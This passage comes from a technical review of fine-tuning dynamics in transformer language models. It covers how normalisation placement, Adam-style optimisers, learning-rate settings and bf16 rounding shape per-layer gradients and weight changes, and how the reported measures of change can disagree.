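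A weakness of this analysis is that it holds $A$ and $B$ constant. A block with an input of fixed size can make the stream grow faster than linearly only if its own output grows, and larger weights would normally raise its derivative too. *Learning in Compact Spaces* similarly notes that a late block needs an output comparable in size to the whole stream to have much influence, and that it probably gets this from the learned scale in its normalisation. Direct measurement is therefore more convincing than the bound. Sun and colleagues plotted the Jacobians of LLaMA2-7B, a pretrained pre-norm model, and found that the later blocks did come progressively closer to the identity.

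A near-identity block can still receive a substantial weight gradient, because its Jacobian measures how its output responds to its input, not how the loss responds to its weights. If the last ten blocks were all close to the identity, the backward signal would pass through them nearly unchanged, and their weight gradients would be similar for inputs of similar size. Gradient size would then stay level across these blocks rather than rising towards the loss.

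### Measurements in language models

In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) measured gradients early in the training of 12-layer language models with 125 million parameters. They recorded the average L1 norm of the gradients (the sum of their absolute values) for the second feed-forward matrix in layers 0, 1, 6, 10 and 11. In the post-norm model, later layers had much larger gradients, and the early layers' gradients soon vanished. In the pre-norm model, the early layers had significantly larger gradients than the later ones.

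*Mix-LN* found the same reversal in two LLaMA-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in the position of the normalisation. Both measurements come from the start of training. Kim and colleagues compared initialisation with the end of training in their larger models. They found that, going back towards the input, the pre-norm gradients grew at initialisation and the post-norm gradients shrank at the end of training.

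The post-norm result is consistent with the usual explanation for BERT, which is also post-norm, but it may not apply to BERT because BERT trained successfully and the post-norm model of Kim and colleagues trained poorly. Their model's evaluation loss was 5.38, compared with 3.29 for the pre-norm model. Explaining the changes in a fine-tuned BERT would require measuring the gradients of BERT itself on the new task.

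### Designs that make the profile more even

Several teams treated the uneven gradients as a defect and changed the architecture to make them more even. NormFormer adds normalisation after the attention sublayer and inside the feed-forward sublayer, along with a learned scale for each attention head. The learned scales of the added feed-forward normalisation were smaller in the early layers, which reduced both the inputs to those layers' second feed-forward matrix and the gradients for it. For the same computing time, NormFormer lowered the 125-million-parameter model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) from 21.09 to 20.34.

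Mix-LN uses post-norm in the first quarter of the layers and pre-norm in the rest. The post-norm layers shrink the gradients where pre-norm would make them largest, and gradients at initialisation became more even across layers. Perplexity in a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 18.65 to 18.18. With post-norm in half the layers it rose to 18.86, and with post-norm throughout, training failed. A 7-billion-parameter model needed a much smaller share of post-norm layers, two of 32, to remain stable.

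Kim and colleagues studied a third arrangement, which they named Peri-LN, with normalisation on both sides of each sublayer:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{LN}\big(F(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))\big).$$

The second normalisation limits what each sublayer can add, so the variance grows about linearly even after training. The gradients were similar across layers both at initialisation and at the end of training. The open model families Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use this placement, so a gradient profile from a Llama model may not apply to Gemma 2, even though people often call both pre-norm.

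Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. In a model with 130 million parameters, this made the variance of the later layers several times smaller. Its effect on weight gradients is harder to predict, because they depend on both the backward signal and the layer's input. In later layers, the smaller residual stream strengthens the backward signal, but the scaling shrinks the input.

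Sun and colleagues report that LayerNorm Scaling lowers loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters and makes the later layers contribute more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) did not reproduce the effect on later layers. On its three measures of how models use their depth, LayerNorm Scaling had no discernible benefit and seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers.

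*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Post-norm training diverged from 192 layers onwards. Peri-norm and LayerNorm Scaling became worse beyond 96 layers, while pre-norm kept improving up to 256 and was worse at 512. A design with even gradients across layers at ordinary depth may therefore still train poorly when it is much deeper.

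These designs also change the model's activations, so their better scores do not show that similar gradient sizes across layers caused the improvement. Moving or adding a normalisation can reverse or flatten the pattern of gradient sizes across layers without changing any layer's position relative to the loss, and this result is more useful for the first link.

### A result in the opposite direction

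Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Taming LLMs by Scaling Learning Rates with Gradient Grouping*, report the opposite pattern in a pre-norm model, with smaller gradient norms in the earlier layers and larger ones in the deeper layers. They pretrained the model, a LLaMA-style design with 1 billion parameters, on C4, a large collection of web text. They suggest that the gradients differ because deeper layers model more complex relationships, but they did not test this explanation.

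| Study | Model and stage | What it measured | Largest gradients, post-norm | Largest gradients, pre-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Translation model, 6 + 6 layers, initialisation | Norm of the average gradient, feed-forward matrices | Near the output | Almost level |
| Shleifer and colleagues | 125M parameters, early in training | L1 norm, second feed-forward matrix | Near the output | Near the input |
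| *Mix-LN* | 130M parameters, start of training | Norm for each layer | Near the output | Near the input |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.5B parameters, two stages | Norm for each layer | Near the output (end of training) | Near the input (initialisation) |
| Li and colleagues | 1B parameters, during pretraining | L2 norm for each layer | Not compared | Near the output |

The results probably disagree partly because they come from different stages of training. The other pre-norm results come from initialisation or soon afterwards, when the random-weight estimate should work best. Li and colleagues took related measurements from the same model after 5,000 of 100,000 steps, by which time its activations could have changed considerably. That could matter because, as Kim and colleagues show, the gradient of the last feed-forward matrix in a pre-norm block is proportional to the size of the activations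 entering that matrix. If training makes these activations especially large in late blocks, the gradients there can rise even when the backward signal does not.

Gradients may also be large at both ends of the network. In the two pretrained Llama 3.2 models from the previous section, squared gradients were generally larger in the early blocks but rose again at the end. A comparison of only "early" and "late" layers could therefore show larger gradients in either group, depending on which blocks it includes. Li and colleagues count the embedding layer among the earlier layers. Its gradient is a special case because most rows in an input embedding matrix belong to tokens that do not occur in a given batch.

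The choice of norm can also change the ranking. Suppose one matrix has a million gradient entries of 0.001, while another has 10,000 entries of 0.05 and zeros elsewhere. The first gradient has the larger L1 norm, at 1,000 compared with 500. But the second has the larger L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, at 5 compared with 1. This could matter in practice, since Li and colleagues found that a small fraction of the weights contributed much of the total gradient.

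Most of the evidence suggests that gradients in pre-norm models are larger in the early layers near the start of training. The evidence is much less consistent for pretrained models, which are the ones people fine-tune.

### How the fine-tuning data affect the profile

Gradient size can depend on the training data, even when the model and its weights are the same. In *What Happened in LLMs Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (2025), Ming Li, Yanhong Li and Tianyi Zhou measured the gradients of the attention matrices in several pretrained models. They compared training answers with and without a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that leads to the answer. The gradients were larger and varied more from layer to layer when the answers had no reasoning than when they had detailed reasoning.

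Part of the explanation is probably how predictable the tokens are. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is $p(y) - 1$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives that token. The derivative is −0.8 at a probability of 20% and −0.05 at 95%. For an answer consisting of one token at 20%, its magnitude is therefore 0.8. For a written solution of 100 tokens, with 95 at 95% and five at 20%, the average magnitude is about 0.09. The signal from the written solution is thus roughly nine times weaker before any layer has affected it.

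Length alone does not seem to produce the effect of detailed reasoning, since the same researchers found that lengthening responses did not have that effect on tasks that tested knowledge. With reasoning data, the gradients also differed between correct and irrelevant reasoning.

The smaller differences between layers may only reflect smaller gradients overall. If every layer's gradient becomes nine times smaller, the absolute differences between layers also become nine times smaller, but the ratio of the last layer to the first stays the same. The first link is a claim about relative size, so a test of it should report ratios as well as differences.

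### A procedure for measuring the profile

Like the ratio check in the previous section, a full depth profile needs the original weights and the fine-tuning data, before the first update. The loss should cover the same tokens as in the real run, since many runs compute the loss only on the answer. Repeating the measurement on ordinary pretraining text shows how much of the profile comes from the model and how much from the new data. Repeating it at a few later checkpoints shows whether the profile persists.

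The number of batches matters because each batch gives a noisy estimate of a layer's gradient. Suppose the layer's average gradient has norm 1 and the noise in a single batch has norm 10. The norm from one batch will be about 10, almost all of it noise. Averaging the gradients of 100 batches before taking the norm reduces the noise to 1 and the norm to about 1.4. Averaging the 100 separate norms would still give about 10. The norm of the averaged gradient is useful for studying the direction that the batches share, while the average of the norms is useful for estimating the size of a typical gradient that the optimiser receives.

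A researcher can check whether there are enough batches by splitting them in half and averaging the gradients in each half, giving $\bar g_A$ and $\bar g_B$. The two halves have independent noise, so the inner product $\bar g_A \cdot \bar g_B$ estimates the squared norm of the shared gradient without being inflated by the noise. If the halves produce clearly different depth profiles, the researcher needs more batches. A fixed number such as 100 may be enough for one dataset but not for another.

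It is best to record the gradient of each matrix separately and compare matrices of the same kind, such as the second feed-forward matrix in each block, because a single total per layer can hide opposite trends in attention and feed-forward weights. If a total is necessary, it should be the square root of the sum of the squared L2 norms. The researcher should record gradients before clipping, which limits their overall size, and after removing any scaling the software applied for numerical precision.

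Raw gradient norms test the first link directly, but they depend partly on how the model is parameterised. In a pre-norm block, doubling the learned scale of the normalisation and halving the matrix that follows leaves the model's outputs unchanged but doubles that matrix's gradient. Dividing the gradient norm by the weight norm makes the discrepancy fourfold, because the weights have also halved.

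The divided value, $\lVert G\rVert/\lVert W\rVert$, is still useful under plain gradient descent, where multiplying it by the learning rate gives the relative size of the next update. The product $\lVert G\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert$, which stays the same in the doubling example, is better for comparing how sensitive the loss is to the same percentage change in different matrices. A report of a gradient profile should therefore give the raw gradient norms and the weight norms separately, so that readers can calculate either quantity.

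## From gradient to weight change: what the optimiser does

The second step in the popular argument is that weights change more in layers with larger gradients. This follows almost directly from the update rule of plain gradient descent, but not from the rules of Adam or AdamW, the usual optimisers for fine-tuning. With these, how far a layer's weights move depends mainly on how consistently its gradients point the same way from step to step.

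### The two update rules

Plain gradient descent changes the weights by $\Delta\theta_t = -\eta\, g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If every gradient in one layer becomes 100 times larger, every update in that layer does too.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define them as

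$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 .$$

With the default settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first average mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and the second the last thousand or so. Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is

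$$\Delta\theta_t = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

If a layer's gradients are 100 times larger throughout training, $\hat m_t$ is 100 times larger and $\hat v_t$ is 10,000 times larger. Adam divides $\hat m_t$ by the square root of $\hat v_t$, which is also 100 times larger, so the two factors cancel. For example, with a learning rate of 0.00002, Adam moves a weight by 0.00002 per step whether its gradient is 0.001 or 0.1 at every step. Plain gradient descent would move it by 0.00000002 per step with the smaller gradient and 0.000002 with the larger one.

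The cancellation fails when gradients are close to $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a weight with a constant gradient of $10^{-8}$ moves by only half the learning rate per step, so multiplying its gradient by 100 nearly doubles its update. This may be one reason AdamW did not fix the post-norm models described earlier, whose gradients shrank by many orders of magnitude.

It also fails temporarily when gradients change size during training, because $\hat v_t$ adjusts more slowly than $\hat m_t$. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated Adam's steps for an artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large, constant ones. The step size rose to 6.57 times the learning rate after 12 large gradients, then fell back towards the learning rate. The theoretical maximum with the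 default settings is about 7.3 times the learning rate. If gradients shrink instead, updates stay unusually small until $\hat v_t$ has fallen. Adam scales each weight's updates using only that weight's recent gradients, not those of other layers.

### How the steps add up

Individual updates can be similar in size across layers and still produce very different total changes. Suppose a weight's gradient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from batch to batch. Its average square is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, so the average Adam update has a size of about

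$$\eta\,\frac{|\mu|}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}} .$$

Kingma and Ba call the ratio $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ a signal-to-noise ratio. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) separates the update into the sign of the averaged gradient and a factor that depends on its variance. The average update equals the learning rate when there is no noise, and falls to about a tenth of it when the noise is ten times the mean gradient.

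Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight whose gradients all have the same sign and similar sizes moves by up to $1{,}000 \times 0.00002 = 0.02$. If the signs are random, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance is proportional to the square root of the number of steps, which gives $\sqrt{1{,}000}\times 0.00002 \approx 0.0006$. In the five language models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the median weight had a size between 0.010 and 0.018. A movement of 0.02 would be larger than such a weight, while a movement of 0.0006 would be about 3–6% of it.

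When gradient signs are random, momentum (the averaging in $m_t$) shrinks individual steps to about 0.23 times the learning rate. It hardly affects the total weight change, because consecutive steps share most of the same gradients and so tend to point the same way.

Even a weakly consistent gradient matters over a long run, because the steady part of the movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. If the mean gradient is a tenth of the noise, the steady part exceeds the random part after about 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, the steady part is about 0.002, three times the random part.

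The optimiser can therefore reverse which of two layers changes more. In the following example, layer A's gradients are 100 times larger than layer B's, but their signs are random:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of each weight | 0.1, random sign | 0.001, constant sign |
| Change after 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent, $\eta = 0.01$ | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Change after 1,000 steps of Adam, $\eta = 0.00002$ | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

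A researcher who records the updates during training can separate step size from consistency by calculating, for each layer,

$$S = \frac{\left\lVert\sum_t \Delta W_t\right\rVert}{\sum_t\lVert\Delta W_t\rVert} .$$

The numerator is the layer's total weight change, and the denominator is the length of the path it took. $S$ is 1 if every step points in the same direction. For 1,000 steps with random gradients, $S$ is about 0.03 without momentum and 0.14 with Adam's default momentum. If two layers have equal path lengths but different values of $S$, the layer with the higher $S$ changes more because its steps are more consistent in direction.

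### Evidence from training runs

Gradient consistency varies greatly between kinds of training. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers. They measured the cosine similarity between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. A few weights with very large gradients can dominate a cosine similarity, so the 0.997 does not mean that nearly every weight had a consistent gradient. A single figure also does not show whether later layers had more consistent gradients than early ones.

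In Billa's measurements of BERT, smaller but more consistent gradients accompanied a steeper depth profile. Final-layer gradients for next-sentence prediction (judging whether one sentence followed another in the original text) were about half as large as those for predicting masked words, but far more consistent, with a ratio of mean to standard deviation of 0.62 compared with 0.08. Representation change rose about four times as steeply towards the output for next-sentence prediction. Billa traces the consistency to the pretrained prediction layer, which answered "next sentence" for 88% of inputs, although that was the correct answer for only half of all inputs. Most training examples therefore needed a similar correction.

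Factors other than consistency also mattered, because Barlow Twins, another training objective, had a ratio of almost zero but its profile was still about twice as steep as that of masked-word prediction. These results also describe changes in activations, which can depend on more than the size of the weight change.

Changing the optimiser gives more direct evidence about weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, using AdamW, plain gradient descent and two intermediate methods. They counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001.

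| Optimiser | Divides by gradient size | Uses momentum | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 8.7% |
| RMSProp | Yes | No | 13.5% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | No | Yes | 0.01% |
| Plain gradient descent | No | No | 0.01% |

The two methods that divide by gradient size changed hundreds of times more weights than plain gradient descent did. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the division enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove. AdamW and plain gradient descent had similar average scores (55.6 and 55.8), so the number of changed weights was a poor guide to how much the model had improved. The weights that changed under plain gradient descent were not concentrated in particular layers.

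Gradient size can still help to identify which weights are useful to train. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, used a related quantity, the diagonal Fisher information $F_i$. It is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's own responses with respect to weight $i$. For several training methods, they proved that the expected gradient satisfies

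$$|g_i| \le c\,\sqrt{F_i},$$

where $c$ depends on the training signal. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the top 0.1% by Fisher information and freezing the rest achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, much more than training equally large random selections did.

This result supports a weaker version of the second link, in which sensitive weights offer an efficient way to learn. It does not show that these weights change the most when all weights are trainable. The inequality applies to a single step, and Zhang and colleagues point out that learning over a whole run also depends on the optimiser. They also selected individual weights from across the model, so the result does not compare early and late layers.

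### Learning rates, clipping and weight decay

Layer-wise learning-rate decay, a common training setting, deliberately gives each layer a slightly lower rate than the layer above it. Billa's standard runs multiplied the rate by 0.95 at each step down, a much smaller reduction than Howard and Ruder's division by 2.6. Even so, the first layer receives 57% of the last layer's rate in a 12-layer model and 31% in a 24-layer model. Adam's step is proportional to the learning rate, so these differences carry over almost directly to the weight changes. A 5% reduction per layer can therefore affect how weight change varies with depth more than a hundredfold difference in gradient size can.

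To check whether layer-wise learning-rate decay caused this pattern, Billa also trained with one learning rate for all layers. The activations still changed most near the output, so the decay did not create the pattern, though it may have strengthened it in the standard runs.

Gradient clipping limits the combined gradient norm of the whole model, often to 1. Suppose the last of 12 layers has a gradient norm of 10 and each of the others has a norm of 0.1. The combined norm is about 10, so clipping divides every gradient by about 10, and the ratios between layers stay the same. Under plain gradient descent, this makes every update about ten times smaller. Under Adam, clipping by the same factor at every step would cancel out, but clipping only occasional large gradients reduces the influence of those batches on the running averages.

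Weight decay shrinks each weight slightly at every step. AdamW subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta$ from each weight $\theta$ in addition to the usual update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. With Billa's settings, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.00002$, 1,000 steps shrink a weight by 0.02%. If all layers have the same learning rate, their weights shrink by the same proportion, so weight decay has little effect on the depth profile of a typical short run.

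### LoRA's first steps

LoRA's matrix $\theta_B$ starts at zero, so only $\theta_B$ has a non-zero gradient at the first step. Adam moves each entry of $\theta_B$ by about the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. The size of the first weight change therefore depends mainly on the learning rate and on $\theta_A$, which starts at small random values.

At the second step, the gradient for $\theta_A$ is small because it has $\theta_B$ as a factor, and the entries of $\theta_B$ are still about the size of the learning rate $\eta$. Adam still moves the entries of $\theta_A$ by about $0.74\eta$, as long as their gradients are well above $\epsilon$. Plain gradient descent would move them by a much smaller amount, proportional to $\eta^2$. LoRA with Adam therefore starts with steps of similar size in every layer, even where the layers' gradients differ in size.

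To compare weight changes across layers, a researcher should calculate the product $\theta_B\theta_A$ for each layer. The two factors are not meaningful separately, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the model unchanged.

### When rounding removes updates

A layer can also appear unchanged because its updates were too small for the number format that stores its weights. Many developers store weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between a weight $w$ and the next bf16 value is between $|w|/256$ and $|w|/128$. If an update is smaller than half that gap, rounding returns the weight to its old value.

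The usual safeguard is to keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision. The optimiser adds its updates to this copy, where they can accumulate, and the model computes with a rounded version. Without the master copy, the weight of 0.012 in the earlier example would not change. Each update is 0.00002, which is less than half the gap between neighbouring representable values (about 0.00003), so rounding would remove all 1,000 updates even though they all have the same sign.

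Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured this effect in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of these models, SmolVLA, rounding would have erased an update as large as the learning rate, 0.0001, for 12% of the weights. Rounding actually erased at least 79% of the updates at every training step Singh checked, because most of Adam's updates were much smaller than the learning rate. Noisy gradients would produce updates this small.

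The lost updates had a large effect when the learning rate was ten times lower. SmolVLA succeeded in 4.3% of attempts at a set of robot tasks when most of its trainable weights were in bf16, and in 49.3% with a 32-bit copy of those weights. Its training loss fell in both cases, so a developer watching only the loss could have missed the problem.

Rounding affects larger weights more because the gaps between neighbouring values are wider. A layer with large weights may therefore change less than one with small weights, even if Adam computes the same updates for both. Rounding affects LoRA less because its added matrices start at zero or at small values. Singh estimated that, at LoRA's usual learning rates, rounding would erase almost no updates the size of the learning rate, but did not measure smaller updates.

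Even with a master copy, comparing published bf16 models can miss small changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 0.6–18.8% of weights were typically unchanged in bf16 after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 36–92% after reinforcement learning. A weight that appears unchanged may still have received a gradient at every step. In Miahi and Belilovsky's reinforcement-learning runs, about 99% of weights had non-zero gradients at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next.

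### The LARS and LAMB trust ratio

Adam makes updates similar in absolute size, so it does not equalise relative changes. If a typical weight is 0.01 in one matrix and 0.03 in another, a step of 0.00002 changes the first by 0.2% and the second by 0.07%. The optimisers LARS (2017) and LAMB (2020) were designed to stabilise training on very large batches by making each layer's step proportional to the size of its weights. Leaving out weight decay, both use a rule of the form

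$$\Delta W_l = -\eta\,\frac{\lVert W_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert}\,u_l .$$

For LARS, $u_l$ is the layer's gradient, usually averaged with momentum, while for LAMB it is the step Adam would take. The fraction is called the trust ratio. Taking norms on both sides gives $\lVert\Delta W_l\rVert/\lVert W_l\rVert = \eta$, so every layer changes by the same proportion at each step. Billa instead uses "trust ratio" for this proportion, which the equal-step control fixes at 0.001.

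Layers that move by the same proportion at each step can still end up at very different distances from their starting weights. After 1,000 steps of 0.1%, a layer could have moved by as much as its original weight norm if every step pointed the same way, but by only about 3% of that norm if the directions were random and independent. The rule can also amplify noise, because a layer with almost no useful gradient still moves by the full proportion.

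### A test on Gemma-2-2B

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) tests whether gradient size predicts which parts of a real model change most. It uses Gemma-2-2B, a 26-block Google model whose base and instruction-following ("instruct") versions are both public.

Wang calculated the base model's gradient for the ordinary next-token loss on 12 short English texts, which included facts, code, stories and questions with answers. Wang divided each block's gradient norm by its weight norm to get a relative gradient, then measured each block's divergence between the base and instruct models. Divergence was 1 minus the average cosine similarity across the block's 11 sets of weights, so 0 means that the direction of the weights did not change.

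Blocks with larger relative gradients did not tend to change more. The Pearson correlation between relative gradient and divergence was −0.12, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. The rank correlation was similar, at −0.10. The relative gradient peaked in blocks 12–17 and declined in blocks 22–25, while divergence rose almost steadily with depth.

| Blocks | Average relative gradient | Average divergence |
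|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.0447 | 0.00071 |
| 12–25 | 0.0402 | 0.00113 |

The later group diverged about 60% more, even though its gradients were about 10% smaller. This counts against the simple explanation for this model, but the gradients came from only twelve generic texts. The data Google used for post-training, which is not public, may produce a different gradient profile. The gradients were also measured only on the base model, before post-training, and could have changed during it.

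With only 26 blocks, the correlation is imprecise. If the blocks were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to 0.28, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one. Such a relationship is also hard to find in Gemma 2, because its normalisation tends to make gradients similar across layers.

The result may also depend on how Wang measured change. Wang's second measure, relative weight change, was greatest in blocks 5–14 and fell towards the output. The gradients fell in the last blocks too, so a correlation using this measure might have been positive. The two measures are hard to reconcile. For a single matrix, a relative change of 0.022, the lowest value among the late blocks, allows a divergence of at most about 0.00024. Averaging over the 11 sets of weights could explain part of the discrepancy.

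Wang leaves three explanations open. The first is that small changes accumulate with depth. This would explain a growing difference in activations, but it explains the weight changes less well unless later blocks also adapt to the altered outputs of earlier ones. The second is that the later blocks' gradients pointed in a more consistent direction during post-training without being larger, which Adam would turn into a larger weight change. The third is that the real post-training data had a different gradient profile from the 12 texts. Separating these explanations would require the post-training data or checkpoints saved during the run. With frequent checkpoints, a researcher could estimate $S$ for each block and test the second explanation directly.

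## Measuring how much each layer's weights changed

In Gemma-2-2B, the later blocks changed most by one measure and the middle blocks by another. This can happen in any model, because there are several reasonable ways to define how much a layer has changed. Published results also differ for reasons other than the choice of measure. In some models the later layers change most, while in others all layers change by similar amounts, or the change peaks in the middle, at both ends or near the input.

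### Four measures of weight change

Let $W_0$ be a layer's weights before fine-tuning, $W_1$ its weights afterwards, and $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert W\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Researchers commonly use four measures:

- Absolute change, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F$. This grows with the size of the matrix. If every weight moves by 0.001, the result is 1 for a matrix with a million weights and 10 for one with a hundred million.
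- Relative change, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F / \lVert W_0\rVert_F$. Dividing by the original norm corrects for the number of weights, but the result is also large when the original weights are small. It does not show whether many weights moved slightly or a few moved a long way.
- Cosine similarity, $\langle W_0, W_1\rangle / (\lVert W_0\rVert_F \lVert W_1\rVert_F)$, where $\langle W_0, W_1\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching weights. One minus this value stays at 0 if training multiplies every weight by the same positive factor.
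- Share of weights changed, the fraction of weights that moved by more than a threshold $\tau$. This depends heavily on $\tau$, and it counts a weight that barely passed the threshold the same as one that moved a hundred times as far.

Suppose layer A's weights have a norm of 50 and change by 0.5, while layer B's weights have a norm of 100 and change by 0.8. Layer B has the larger absolute change, but layer A has the larger relative change, at 1% compared with 0.8%.

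The other measures depend on how the change is distributed. Suppose each layer has a million weights. In layer A, every weight has a size of 0.05 and grows by 1%. In layer B, every weight has a size of 0.1, and training moves 10,000 of them up or down at random by 0.008.

| Measure | Layer A | Layer B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Relative change | 1% | 0.8% | A |
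| 1 minus cosine similarity | 0 | 0.000032 | B |
| Share that moved by more than 0.0001 | 100% | 1% | A |
| Share that moved by more than 0.001 | 0% | 1% | B |

A formula connects relative change to cosine similarity. If $\varepsilon$ is the relative change and $r$ is the new norm divided by the old one, then

$$\varepsilon^2 = (r-1)^2 + 2r\,(1-\cos).$$

When the norm stays the same, $1-\cos$ equals $\varepsilon^2/2$, so a relative change of 10% still gives a cosine of 0.995. The squaring also exaggerates differences between layers, since doubling the relative change makes $1-\cos$ four times as large.

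Cosine similarity misses the $(r-1)^2$ term, which comes from changes in the overall scale of the weights. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found this kind of scaling in real models. They compared the singular values of base and fine-tuned models, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions. Fine-tuning multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor in every layer, except that the attention output matrices of reasoning models had higher factors. The singular vectors also rotated, which cosine similarity does detect.

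### How averaging, rescaling and rounding affect the result

A block contains several sets of weights, and studies combine their changes in different ways. Suppose a block has a matrix of norm 100 and a normalisation vector of norm 10, and each changes by 1. The average of their relative changes is 5.5%, but the relative change of all the weights together is only 1.4%. Wang, who studied Gemma-2-2B and seven other models, averages the relative changes, so a short normalisation vector counts as much as a matrix with millions of weights.

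Changes that cancel out, such as doubling a normalisation scale and halving the next matrix, can also affect these measures. Wang tested this by multiplying the entries of a normalisation scale by random factors between 0.5 and 2, then adjusting the next matrices to compensate. In one block from each of three models, this made the relative difference between the base and fine-tuned attention weights 7–23 times larger, while the cosine similarity stayed above 0.94.

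The rounding described in the previous section also occurs when a developer adds a finished LoRA update to bf16 weights. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) added a small LoRA update to the bf16 weights of a 120-billion-parameter model, and only 2.6% of the weights changed. The change that remained after rounding had 34% of the original update's norm and a cosine similarity to that update of about 0.26.

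Smaller updates lost a larger share of their norm to rounding. At step 5 of training, when the LoRA update was much smaller, only 7% of its norm remained. Rounding can therefore exaggerate the difference between two layers' updates. For LoRA, calculating the change from the trained matrices avoids this problem.

### Where the largest changes occur

One of the steepest rises in weight change towards the output occurred in a model of planetary orbits. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) took a 109-million-parameter transformer that had learned to predict orbits and fine-tuned all of it to predict gravitational force. The relative weight change was below 0.02 in blocks 0–4 and above 0.10 in blocks 5–10. In the deeper blocks, the feed-forward matrices and attention output matrices changed most.

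This profile supports the common pattern, but distance from the loss does not explain it well. Each block is only one step closer to the loss than the block before it, so this explanation would suggest a gradual rise rather than the jump of at least fivefold between blocks 4 and 5. The fine-tuning was also unusual, because its learning rate of 0.001 was 50 times the rate in Billa's runs and every star in the training data had the same mass. Internò and colleagues argue that the model discarded information about speed and distance because it could fit such narrow data without it.

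Zhao and colleagues also found the largest changes in the top layers, but they measured absolute change, and only in the attention matrices. They left out the feed-forward matrices, which contain most of the weights in a typical block.

The pattern varies across Wang's eight pairs of base and instruct models. In Llama-3.1-8B, relative change was between 4% and 5% in all 32 blocks. In the 16-block Llama-3.2-1B, the first and last blocks changed most, but relative change ranged only from about 12% to 17% across the blocks.

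The most-changed block in Mistral-7B-v0.3 moved about 2.5 times as far as its least-changed block, a proportionally wider spread than in Llama-3.2-1B. Its profile still looks flat when plotted beside the Llama-3.2 models, because its relative changes are only 0.4–1%. The average change also differed greatly between releases, from 61% in the first Gemma 2B model to 0.6% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. Dividing each profile by its own average makes their shapes easier to compare.

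Chen, Lai and colleagues (*Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, 2025) trained a Qwen model on 200,000 Tibetan texts and then on 50,000 instructions and translations. The paper calls the model Qwen2.5-3B in most places and Qwen3-4B in others. The largest changes were outside the transformer blocks, in the input embeddings and the output matrix, followed by the feed-forward "gate" matrices in layers 21–26. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 blocks, those layers are about 60–75% of the way to the output.

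Chen and colleagues measured absolute change, which tends to be greater for larger matrices. If an embedding matrix has 15 times as many weights as a gate matrix, and every weight changes by the same amount, the embedding matrix's absolute change is almost four times as large. Part of the reported difference could therefore come from matrix size, although learning to read and write Tibetan could well require large changes to the embeddings and the output matrix.

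The norms of the weight changes from the two stages of training had a correlation of about 1.0 across the model's components. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the second stage stayed largely within the same subspace of the weights as the first. Norms cannot establish this, because two changes can have the same norm in every layer and still point in unrelated directions.

### A profile that peaks near the input

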